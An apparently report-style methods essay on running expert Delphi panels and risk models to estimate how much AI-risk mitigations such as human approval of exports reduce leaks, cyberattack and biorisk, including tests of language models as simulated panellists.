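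Having experts rate every mitigation on effectiveness before they see any question about ease can weaken the halo effect, though it takes longer because they have to read each item again. Asking for costs in dollars and hours probably helps too, since an expert who favours a mitigation can easily change a rating from 3 to 4 but may hesitate to halve an estimate of staff time that colleagues will check.

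## Running the rounds and judging agreement

In a Delphi study, the summary that experts see between rounds and when the organisers stop both affect how much the experts end up agreeing. They also affect whether that agreement is any evidence of how well the mitigation works.

### From the first ratings to the last

In the first round of a classical Delphi, panellists name the issues they think matter instead of giving ratings, and the organisers then turn those issues into a questionnaire (Rowe and Wright, 2001, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*). Most organisers skip this round to save time. A firm could still use a short version to ask panellists what might go wrong with each mitigation, before ratings could influence their answers.

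In the first rating round, each expert reads an item, gives an estimate and writes a sentence or two to explain it. A useful reason is specific enough for someone else to check, such as "reviewers will approve nearly everything by the third month" rather than "human oversight is weak".

The organisers then prepare the summary. A median can hide a divided panel, so it helps to add a histogram. Saeri and colleagues sent the MIT panel histograms, the experts' anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries of those comments. Including the original comments was sensible because a summary can easily leave out an important one.

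Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking every expert for reasons, not just those whose estimates fall outside the middle half, because people can arrive at the same number in different ways. Two experts might both expect human approval of large exports to cut leaks by 40%. One thinks tired reviewers will miss the rest, and the other thinks attackers will split their exports into batches too small to need approval. The firm would respond to the first problem by hiring more reviewers and to the second by lowering the size at which exports need approval.

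Thirty experts explaining their ratings of 25 mitigations would produce 750 comments to read for each scale. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) warn in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that people with too much information to weigh may stop trying to make reasoned decisions. Grouping comments that make the same argument would shorten the reading without removing minority views.

Finally, the experts revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saves time but makes it very easy to leave an answer unchanged. An unchanged rating could then mean that the expert reconsidered it and kept it, or that she skipped it. A box marked "I have reconsidered this and am keeping it" would help distinguish these cases.

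### Seven experts and two rounds

In an invented panel, seven experts estimate how much human approval (A) would reduce the hypothetical firm's risk of a leak.

| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 40% | 70 points |
| Round 2 | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 40% | 35 points |

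The range halves while the median stays at 40%, but the narrower range could be wrong. If the true reduction is 15%, it falls inside the first-round range but outside the second-round range. With the firm's starting risk of 20%, the second-round range implies that approval would leave a risk of between 8% and 15%, when the real figure would be 17%. The firm might miss this error if it concludes from the narrower range that the experts had rejected the extreme answers and confirmed the middle one.

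The two experts who were closest to the truth both moved away from it. The experts' mean error still fell from 31 to 27 percentage points, because the three highest estimates came down so far. The panel's median was 25 points too high in both rounds. An organiser who checks only whether individual experts improved could therefore think the rounds had helped, even though the panel's answer was just as wrong as before.

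Everyone in this example moved exactly halfway towards the median. They could have done that without reading the arguments, so convergence alone is very weak evidence that anyone learned anything.

### What the rounds do to accuracy

Real panels do seem to benefit from Delphi. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), tallied the results of experiments comparing it with other methods. Leaving out ties, Delphi did better than simply combining separate individual judgments in 12 studies and worse in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. It did not consistently beat other structured methods.

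These counts don't show how large the advantage was, and many of the experiments were poor imitations of a real Delphi. The participants were often students answering almanac questions, and the feedback they received was usually just an average. Expertise may matter a good deal. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow in which computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields, and less accurate on questions outside them.

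It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from feedback. Some later researchers found, as RAND had in its early experiment, that people who answered again without feedback did as well as Delphi groups, or better. Rowe and Wright attribute this to the kind of feedback the Delphi groups received. In an experiment they published in 1996, some people saw the group's averages, some saw the others' reasons without any averages, and some got no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, and their accuracy improved the most.

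In a later experiment, Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) found that feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or of arguments, according to *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014). The evidence on averages alone is therefore mixed, while feedback containing reasons worked well in both experiments. Reasons take little effort to collect, so an organiser can rarely justify leaving them out.

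Experiments inside real Delphi studies can seldom show which kind of feedback makes ratings more accurate, because nobody knows the right answers. They can show only how feedback affects things like agreement. *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) compared how two kinds of feedback affected drop-out, changes of opinion and agreement. *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* measured how many items the panel kept and how much its opinions varied when people saw the ratings of their own group, of several groups separately, or of several groups combined. The trial found no clear difference overall, though opinions varied slightly less among people who saw only their own group's ratings than among those who saw combined ratings. Agreement was already high in the first round, which left little room for feedback to have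 an effect.

### Telling learning from conformity

Experts may change their answers between rounds because they have learned from evidence or an argument, or because they are conforming to the other experts' answers. Conforming can be sensible for someone who knows little about the question, since the group's average may well be better than their guess. But it adds nothing to what the panel knows, because the median already includes everyone's first answer. If experts then move towards the median, the panel only looks more certain.

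Bolger and colleagues use the term "virtuous opinion change" for a change towards a better answer. In their forecasting experiment, people were more likely to change their answers in small and large groups than in medium-sized ones, but group size did not affect the amount of virtuous change. So the number of people who revise their answers is a poor measure of how much they have learned. Bolger and colleagues also point out that apparent consensus around a shared bias may make everybody more confident.

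The opposite fault is also common. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from social psychology research that people give too little weight to the views of others, and that more involvement and motivation can reduce this bias. A panel can have both problems at once, with experts drifting towards a number while ignoring the argument that should have moved them much further. Bolger and Wright recommend asking experts for detailed reasons and using these as the feedback, since they are the best clue to the truth.

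Organisers can look for signs of learning in several ways:

- They can ask anyone who changes an estimate by more than, say, ten points to explain the change. "I hadn't thought of small batches" suggests learning, and "I was a long way from everyone else" suggests conformity.
- They can check whether the median moved. If most of the panel shifts towards two outliers who gave a good argument, conformity is an unlikely explanation. In the invented example, the median didn't move at all.
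- They can show the reasons first, let people revise, and only then show the numbers. Any movement after the numbers appear is probably conformity.
- They can include a few questions whose answers they know, and see whether people move towards the truth.

Asking for explanations is the easiest of these checks, but people don't always know why they changed their minds. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys* examined the reasons that patients and health professionals gave in three Delphis on which outcomes cancer trials should measure. The researchers asked for a reason whenever a new score on the nine-point scale moved an outcome into a different category ("not important", "important" or "critically important"). People often changed a score after considering the outcome from someone else's point of view. That is a good reason to change an answer about what matters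 to patients, but it justifies changing an estimate of how many leaks approval would prevent only if the other person knows something relevant.

Showing reasons before numbers is probably the best check for a small panel, because each expert's ratings can be compared with her own earlier ones. It adds a step to each round, so the organisers might do it for only five or six important mitigations.

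### Adding discussion or seeking disagreement

The procedure described so far is a consensus Delphi, in which organisers want to produce a group estimate and judge how far the experts agree. The IDEA protocol and the policy Delphi have different aims.

| Design | What happens between answers | What the organisers get |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus Delphi | Experts read anonymous answers and reasons | A group estimate and a test of agreement |
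| IDEA protocol | Experts discuss their private estimates in small groups | An average of privately revised estimates |
| Policy Delphi | Experts read and answer opposing arguments | A range of options, with the case for and against each |

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol in a workshop on AI and cyberattacks. For each question, experts had seven and a half minutes to read and enter an estimate with a short reason, five minutes for a moderated discussion, and two and a half minutes to revise. The organisers divided the experts into two groups because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

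The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. The experts don't have to agree, because the final answer is an average of their individual answers. But five minutes of discussion may be too short. Murray and colleagues discovered only after the workshop that two experts had misread the question, and they excluded those experts' answers.

Studies don't clearly show that discussion works better than written feedback. Rowe and Wright reviewed six comparisons of Delphi with the nominal group technique, an older method in which people also make private estimates before and after a discussion. The nominal group technique gave better results in two, Delphi did in one, and the other three found no notable difference. People in a discussion can ask each other what they mean, but they lose the protection of anonymity. For the hypothetical firm, IDEA makes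 most sense if its experts need to work out together how an attacker might get around the approval step, and if a junior reviewer would feel free to contradict the head of security.

A policy Delphi is for questions with no single right answer. Its organisers recruit people who are likely to disagree and try to bring out the assumptions behind each position. The firm could use one to decide how long customers should have to wait for approval, once the panel has estimated how many leaks approval would prevent. The managers would have little use for a compromise number, because they need to know who would object to a delay and why.

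### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used this design to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They tried out their questions at a round table in Brussels in October 2023 and invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Only 12 answered both, so the panel had 29 members.

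In the first round, the experts rated how probable and how desirable various developments were. The two ratings often differed widely. For example, 86% of respondents considered strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Similarly, 81% thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up, and 86% considered this undesirable.

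In the second round, which dealt with specific policies, 84% of respondents said that giving the authorities enough resources to enforce the EU's AI Act was important for keeping it useful as technology changes. Only 50% said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment before they have to comply fully with the law. Four in five rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one respondent in that round came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the make-up of the panel may have increased its confidence in formal regulation.

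The written comments sometimes conflicted with the numerical results. Several experts stressed the importance of citizen participation, yet the panel ranked it last among the priorities. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the experts may have doubted it was feasible. Respondents also complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer, and the researchers dropped such questions from the second round.

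Asking separately about desirability and probability was a good idea, and a panel on mitigations could copy it. The study was closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi, though. In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked new questions, included new people and shared only general findings from the first. They defend this as a way to explore more options and hear more views, which is reasonable. But it meant the experts had little chance to answer one another's arguments, and nobody can tell whether any of them would have changed their minds.

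### How much agreement counts as consensus

An organiser who wants to report consensus needs a rule for what counts as consensus. Ojanen and colleagues added up the answers on two neighbouring points of a five-point scale and called a combined share of 80% or more "high consensus", 70% "medium" and 60% "low". They reported high consensus that severe safety restrictions on large AI models in the next few years were "neutral to unlikely". But 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral point, so the label makes the panel sound much more decided than it was. The panel was also so small that one different answer could have lowered the consensus from high to medium.

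Saeri and colleagues used a stricter rule for the MIT panel's ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. At least 90% of the ratings had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to be exactly on it. However, the study's supplementary material gives the second threshold as 50%, and the figure captions include only the first condition.

The choice of rule can change whether a panel counts as having reached consensus. Suppose 30 experts rate an item, and two give it a 2, six a 3, seventeen a 4 and five a 5. The median is 4, and 28 of the 30 ratings (93%) are within one point of it. But only 57% are exactly 4, so the panel has reached consensus under the 50% rule but not under the 60% rule.

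A consensus rule can also affect which items appear to have the most agreement. The MIT panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5), but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). The median can be 5 only if more than half the ratings are 5, so every such item automatically passes the 50% condition, while an item with a median of 3 can easily fail it. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most at the extremes. That may be true, but if the researchers applied the 50% condition, some of the pattern comes from the rule itself.

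Small panels make percentage rules erratic. In a panel of seven, one dissenter leaves only 86% agreement, so the 90% rule requires everyone to be within one point of the median. If each expert has a 90% chance of being that close, the panel passes 48% of the time. With the same chance per expert, a panel of ten passes 74% of the time, because it can have one dissenter and still meet the rule.

Estimates in percentages need another kind of rule, such as a maximum width for the middle half of the answers. In the example of seven experts, the middle half ran from 20% to 70% in the first round and from 30% to 55% in the second. The second range is 25 points wide, so the panel reached consensus in that round under a limit of 30 points but not under a limit of 20. Neither limit is obviously right, so the organisers should choose one before they see any answers, and publish the full spread of answers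 so that readers can apply their own limit.

### Stability and when to stop

Consensus rules measure how close the experts' answers are to each other, while stability is how little those answers change from one round to the next. A panel that splits between 10% and 70% in both rounds is stable but has no consensus. If all the experts instead move from 20% to 40%, they agree, but the organisers have a good reason to run another round because the answers may still be changing. Saeri and colleagues considered stability-based criteria but rejected them as less transparent to report and harder for readers to interpret.

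The median can stay the same between rounds even when individual experts change their estimates. In the example, the median was 40% in both rounds, yet five of the seven experts changed their estimates by at least ten percentage points. Organisers therefore need to compare each expert's answers across rounds to judge whether the experts have settled.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* (2016) lists three possible rules for ending repeated rounds of judgment: stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the group is close to unanimous, or when people no longer change their answers. Waiting for near-unanimity is the worst choice for a panel on mitigations, because experts with good reasons to disagree would have to keep answering until they gave in or dropped out. Rowe and Wright also warn against adding rounds to force consensus.

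A fixed number of rounds is easier to plan, though research gives only a rough guide to how many are needed. Rowe and Wright cite one experiment in which the quality of the estimates rose until the fourth round, and another in which accuracy rose until the third and then fell. They suggest that three rounds of ratings are generally enough. Stopping too soon can also change the findings. RAND's panel on AI policy grew more sceptical over its rounds, so stopping after the first would have produced more hopeful findings.

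The firm could run two rounds, and a third only if more than a tenth of the estimates moved by over five points between the first and second. If the experts are still divided after that, the reasons for the split are more useful than the median. Suppose four experts estimate about 15% because they expect reviewers to become careless, and three estimate about 65% because they expect reviewers to stay alert. The firm could test this by adding fake dangerous requests to the reviewers' queue for a few weeks and counting how many they approve.

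## Estimating the size of an effect with a risk model

Counting how many fake requests the reviewers approve would measure one step on the path to a leak. A risk model divides the whole path to a harm into steps, and experts estimate the frequency, probability or size of each one separately. They don't have to judge directly how much human approval reduces leaks, because the organisers can calculate that from the step that approval changes.

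### Breaking a leak into steps

The simplest risk model multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Expected harm is the average harm across many imagined repetitions of the same year, most of which may be harmless. In this example model for the hypothetical firm, the probability that an attack succeeds has three parts because an attacker has to get past three obstacles.

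| Quantity | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year to make the agent expose customer records | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the agent follows the attacker's instructions | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the existing access limits fail to stop it | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Chance that the export gets past the approval step | 100% | 60% |
| Cost of a leak | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost a year | $1,125,000 | $675,000 |

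Without approval, the firm can expect 0.225 leaks a year, which means a 20% chance of at least one. Approval prevents 40% of the leaks, lowers the chance of a leak to about 13%, and saves $450,000 a year before subtracting the cost of approval.

In this example, reviewers see two-thirds of dangerous exports and refuse 60% of those, so approval stops 40% and lets 60% through. Separating the two numbers helps the firm improve the mitigation. If the firm lowered the size at which exports need approval and reviewers saw 90% of the dangerous ones, approval would stop 54%. If training instead raised the refusal rate to 75%, approval would stop 50%.

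Experts have to estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. An attacker who has got past the access limits is probably more skilled than average, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of his exports than they would of a random sample.

The model also gives a rough way to estimate the combined effect of mitigations. Suppose an outside test (B) leads the firm to fix its access limits, which then fail half as often. Approval lets through 60% of the remaining risk, so 30% of the original risk is left. Together the two mitigations remove 70%, whereas adding their separate effects (50% and 40%) would give 90%. The 70% estimate is too high if the test mostly helps the firm block crude exports that reviewers would have refused anyway.

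### Carrying the uncertainty through

Nobody knows that there will be exactly 50 attempts. Organisers usually carry this uncertainty through to the result with a Monte Carlo simulation:

1. They turn each expert's lowest, highest and best values for a quantity into a probability distribution.
2. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution and multiplies the values together.
3. It repeats this thousands of times.
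4. The organisers report the average of the results and the range that contains the middle 90%.

Suppose an expert estimates the number of attempts, the probability of success and the cost of a leak, and is 90% sure of each estimate to within a factor of two. Multiplying her three lowest values and then her three highest would give a range from about $140,000 to $9 million. But she is unlikely to be that far off in the same direction on all three. If her errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a simulation gives a 90% range of about $340,000 to $3.7 million. The simulated average is nearly $1.5 million, about 30% more than the product of her best guesses, because a few very costly years raise it.

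Treating an expert's estimates as independent is often unrealistic. If she has underestimated the attackers' skill, she may have set both the number of attempts and their chance of success too low, and the true range is then wider than the simulated one.

When organisers compare the firm with and without approval, they should use the same random draw for every step that approval doesn't change. Otherwise, approval may look useless in many runs only because the computer happened to draw more attempts for the scenario that includes it.

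### From a benchmark score to a probability

In their workshop on AI and cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues used a risk model of a criminal group attacking a large corporation. Experts estimated only one of the model's six components, the probability that the group succeeds in creating malicious software. The organisers gave them a baseline of 25% for a group without a language model, a figure professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

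The organisers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, to describe how capable the language model was. They chose five puzzles that had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each one, experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle the model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models available in early 2025 and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

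The upper range is wide mainly because the workshop's two discussion groups disagreed. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that real attacks are much messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use such a model well.

The published estimates suggest that the discussions widened this split. On the fourth puzzle, the smallest gap between experts from different groups grew from five percentage points (40% and 35%) to 22 (55% and 33%) after the separate discussions. The five final estimates averaged 48%, which was not close to any of them.

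Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others asked whether the model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. Clearer questions would help with these problems, but adding more puzzles would do little to clarify what solving them shows about real attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend measuring the step more directly, for example by comparing how well people perform a task with and without a model.

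All the estimates assume that the criminals can get the model to help them, which is the assumption a safeguard would change. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of success from 25% to 50%, and a safeguard keeps half of the groups from using it. The average chance falls from 50% to 37.5%, a relative risk reduction of only 25%, because the blocked groups can still attack without the model.

### Fifty estimates for one model

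In a larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine complete risk models of cyberattacks and used the same approach to fill them in. The attacks ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplied the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The researchers took the baselines from security reports and case studies, and an expert reviewed each model.

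The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a two-round IDEA study, and nine took part. The nine worked on only one of the models, which described ransomware attacks on small companies. (Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment.) Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, and each of these 50 estimates took four numbers, as in the four-step question for intervals. That came to 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. The researchers had already reduced the work by leaving out steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

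The process took up the experts' spare time for weeks or months, and some of their responses suggest that it was too demanding. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline for a quantity that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which later analysed the panel's written reasons, found that 13% of the spaces for them were blank.

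The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which may be because only probabilities have an upper limit of 100%. For the most capable AI, the panel's median estimate rose from 10 to 30 for the number of criminal groups and from 200 to 400 for the number of attempts per group. Multiplying these medians gives a roughly sixfold increase in attacks, without counting any change in how often they succeed.

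In each run of the simulation, Murray and colleagues drew all the values from a single expert. This handles related errors sensibly, because it keeps a pessimist's high numbers together instead of mixing them with an optimist's low ones. The average total risk was above the middle half of outcomes, so a minority of very high estimates accounted for much of the expected damage. A firm that saw only the average wouldn't know this.

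Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models also leave out new defences by the victims and safeguards on the AI, so the results describe how much risk AI might add. To estimate how much of that risk a mitigation would remove, organisers would have to ask the experts again, at least about the steps the mitigation affects.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

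Experts can also estimate a total risk under different assumptions without estimating the steps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters did this for large language models (LLMs). They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either deliberately or by accident. The median expert's answers were:

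| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory capability | 1.25% |
| The same laboratory capability, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against attempts to trick them into ignoring safety rules. The other was a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders.

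Together, the safeguards lowered the median risk estimate by 68% and removed 89% of the risk that AI had added. At 100,000 or more deaths per epidemic, this is at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. As in the MIT Delphi, though, comparing group figures doesn't show what reduction the typical expert expects. The figures also can't show how much each safeguard contributed.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk* gives only total risks, so a reader can't tell which assumptions produced them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple risk model based on historical cases, expert judgment and comparison with similar events. In one scenario, AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the paper equates to roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing 10,000 by the increase of 0.5 percentage points gives an implied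 toll of about two million deaths per epidemic. A reader who disagrees with that figure can change it and recalculate the expected deaths.

Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts meant their conditional forecasts literally, this finding should have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

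A later survey gives some reason to doubt that it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 superforecasters and specialists after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition now included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths. The two panels had different members, and AI companies had added safeguards in the meantime, but the first panel may also have imagined something quite different from what happened. People who think a capability is many years away may picture it arriving together with many other advances.

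### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

A forecast conditional on a policy estimates how likely the harm is if the policy turns out to be in force. The policy's effect is how much it changes the likelihood of the harm when everything else stays the same. The two can differ because a forecaster who learns that somebody adopted the policy also learns something about the circumstances.

Suppose the hypothetical firm doesn't yet know whether its agent is risky, with a 32% chance of a leak, or fairly safe, with an 8% chance. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall chance of a leak is 20%. Approval would remove 40% of the risk in either case. The managers will soon learn more about the agent and will adopt approval in 80% of the cases where it is risky and 20% of the cases where it is fairly safe.

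An outsider should then put the chance of a leak at about 16% if she hears that the firm has adopted approval, and about 13% if she hears that it has not. Both forecasts are correct, but subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that approval causes leaks. If the firms that adopt approval are the more careful ones, the same subtraction would overstate how much approval reduces leaks.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks. In the actual trial, 5.2% of the people with access to language models completed the main tasks, while the median forecast had been 27%. The forecasters then imagined a repeat in which 25% succeeded with a model and 5% without one, and their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Such a result would be evidence of what models could do outside the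 laboratory, but the trial itself clearly wouldn't cause an outbreak. A mitigation that brought the success rate back to 5% might not return the risk to 0.3%, because people planning an attack may differ from the novices in a trial.

The safeguard question in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk* avoids part of this problem, because the experts assumed the same AI capability with and without the safeguards. But they may have reasoned that governments that require screening of genetic orders would probably take other precautions too. Some of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% could therefore be due to these unstated precautions.

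Panel organisers can reduce the problem by telling experts why the mitigation is there. For example, they could ask experts to suppose that a coin toss decided whether the firm adopted approval, with the same agent, staff and attackers in both cases. It also helps to ask about the effect on one step of a risk model, because a question such as "what share of these exports would reviewers refuse?" leaves less room for guesses about what kind of firm adopts approval.

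### Language models as panel members

Because nine experts had taken so long on one risk model, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight models. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five different descriptions of a cybersecurity specialist and collected its estimates under each. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

They also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware model to compare its estimates with the human panel's. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the human panel's estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, and sometimes estimated a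 lower risk for a more capable AI.

Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* examines simulated panels more systematically. A language model plays each of five experts, and another acts as mediator, summarising their answers between rounds. Since nobody knows the true values that such panels estimate, Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable panel should pass.

In one of these, the simulated experts predicted how often an AI system solves the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, given the scores of other systems. Across three benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers withheld the names of the systems and benchmarks, the predictions became little better than noise,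 which suggests that the simulated experts had used relevant information.

These results are impressive but have limited bearing on mitigations. On one benchmark, much of the correlation came from knowing that AI systems repair security flaws more easily than they detect them. Within a single type of task, the correlation was only 0.71. More importantly, a known system's score can be predicted from similar scores, but an expert on approval has no similar results to consult.

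The simulated experts were also poor at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals.

### Where simulated panels went wrong

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the human ransomware study with simulated panels. The GPT-5.1 run cost $11 and took 11 minutes. The panels again came close to the human medians on probabilities, but not always on quantities. For the number of criminal groups using the most capable AI, the human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower quantities than the humans, so a fixed correction for simulated panels wouldn't work.

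The written reasons did not explain the gap between 27 and 175. Both panels mentioned the same limits on criminal groups, such as law enforcement, but set those limits at very different levels.

Most of the simulated experts also read a question about ransom payments differently from the human experts. The briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay, and a 30% share of victims who pay. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which was arguably a fair reading of the question. But if the risk model applies the 30% as a separate step, starting from $165,000 counts it twice, and the average payment across all victims comes out at about $50,000 instead of $165,000.

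The second round made one panel's estimates worse. In the Claude Opus 4.1 panel, only one simulated expert had read the question as intended, and it answered $575,000. After the mediator described this answer as notably high, the expert lowered it to $275,000 because it was an outlier. Lorenz and Fritz found the misreading in the model's intermediate reasoning, since its written explanations for the panel didn't mention the calculation. After they reworded the question, every simulated expert's first answer was within 6% of $550,000.

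Five simulated experts are also much less diverse than five people, because they are mostly one source answering several times. In the first round, different expert descriptions running on the same language model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same description on different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. The mediator's summary then reduced the gap between descriptions to 0.5 points. Separately, replacing all five specialists with identical "superforecasters" changed the estimates by three points or less.

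Averaging the estimates of a panel like this reduces error only slightly. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), averaging five estimates reduces the typical error by 4%, and averaging a thousand reduces it by 5%. Using models from different companies should help somewhat, but those models have probably learned from many of the same texts. Human experts have read many of these texts too, so agreement between human and simulated panels is weaker evidence than it seems.

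A language model may have seen the answers in its training data. Two of the three benchmarks appeared after the training data of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 ended, but an early version of the third, Cybench, appeared before. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the Cybench scores, the errors were about three to four times as large as in the prediction test, so memory alone can't explain the good results. When they repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise, they could not rule out that the models had seen the answers.

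A simulated panel on mitigations would have the same problem if the model's training data included surveys of human experts. It might rate outside audits highly because those experts did, and the firm would mistake the repeated rating for independent evidence. Questions about the firm's own unpublished results, such as how many fake requests its reviewers approved last month, would be a fairer test.

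For now, simulated panels seem most useful for finding ambiguous questions before human experts see them, and for filling in steps that hardly affect the result. They also make it easier to repeat an exercise when new evidence arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to the sea-level briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Humans should still estimate the steps that determine which mitigation a firm buys. Newer language models may do better, but somebody would have to test them on mitigation effects that could not have been in their training data.

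### What decomposition gains and loses

The main advantage of dividing a risk into steps is that experts can see where they disagree. If one panellist expects approval to prevent 10% of leaks and another expects 60%, a risk model may show that they disagree only about how long reviewers stay alert, which the firm can measure. It would be much harder to learn anything from the two overall percentages alone.

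Errors can multiply, however. If experts overestimate each of five quantities by 30%, the expected harm comes out 3.7 times too high. This matters a lot when the firm compares a mitigation's savings with its cost in dollars, but less for the relative risk reduction, because steps that the mitigation doesn't change cancel out. In the invented model, approval prevents 40% of the leaks whether there are 50 attempts a year or 500, provided reviewers can handle the extra requests. A firm choosing between mitigations that act on the same path can therefore focus on the steps that differ.

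A model can also leave out a path, and estimating the remaining steps carefully won't correct for the omission. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models follow only one route per attack, treat each step as a complete success or failure, and can't cover entirely new kinds of threat. The hypothetical firm's model includes only deliberate attempts, but the agent might also email a customer's records to the wrong person. If such mistakes cause 40% of leaks and approval does nothing to prevent them, approval reduces leaks overall by 24% instead of 40%.

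A simple check is to ask the experts for the overall reduction before they see the model's estimate. If the experts say 20% and the model gives 40%, the organisers can ask which leaks the experts had in mind. One of them may remember the misdirected emails, and the organisers can then add that path to the model.

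## How accurately experts predict the effects of interventions

The firm needs some idea of how accurate experts' estimates usually are if its experts expect human approval to prevent 20% of leaks and the risk model gives 40%. No study appears to have compared experts' ratings of AI mitigations with measured effects. Researchers have made this comparison for other interventions, mostly attempts to change people's behaviour with messages, reminders or small payments. The experts' accuracy varied a lot, partly because predicting an effect takes several skills and people who have one often lack another.

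### Ranking, size and uncertainty

An expert who rates mitigations has to rank them, estimate how large their effects are and judge how far off those estimates might be. In an invented example, three experts try to predict how much three mitigations would cut a firm's leaks. The true reductions are 40% for approval (A), 25% for an outside test (B) and 10% for staff training (C).

| | A | B | C | What the expert gets right |
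|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reduction | 40% | 25% | 10% | |
| Nora | 80% | 50% | 20% | The ranking |
| Omar | 20% | 25% | 30% | The average effect |
| Priya | 28–32% | 23–27% | 18–22% | The ranking and the average effect, but not the uncertainty |

A 20% annual chance of a $5 million leak means an expected loss of $1 million a year. Nora would choose the right mitigation, but she would think approval was worth up to $800,000 a year when it saves $400,000. Omar would choose training, which saves $100,000 instead of the $300,000 he expects. Priya does best overall, but two of her three ranges don't contain the true value, and a firm that believed them would see no reason to test approval before paying for it.

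### Putting interventions in order

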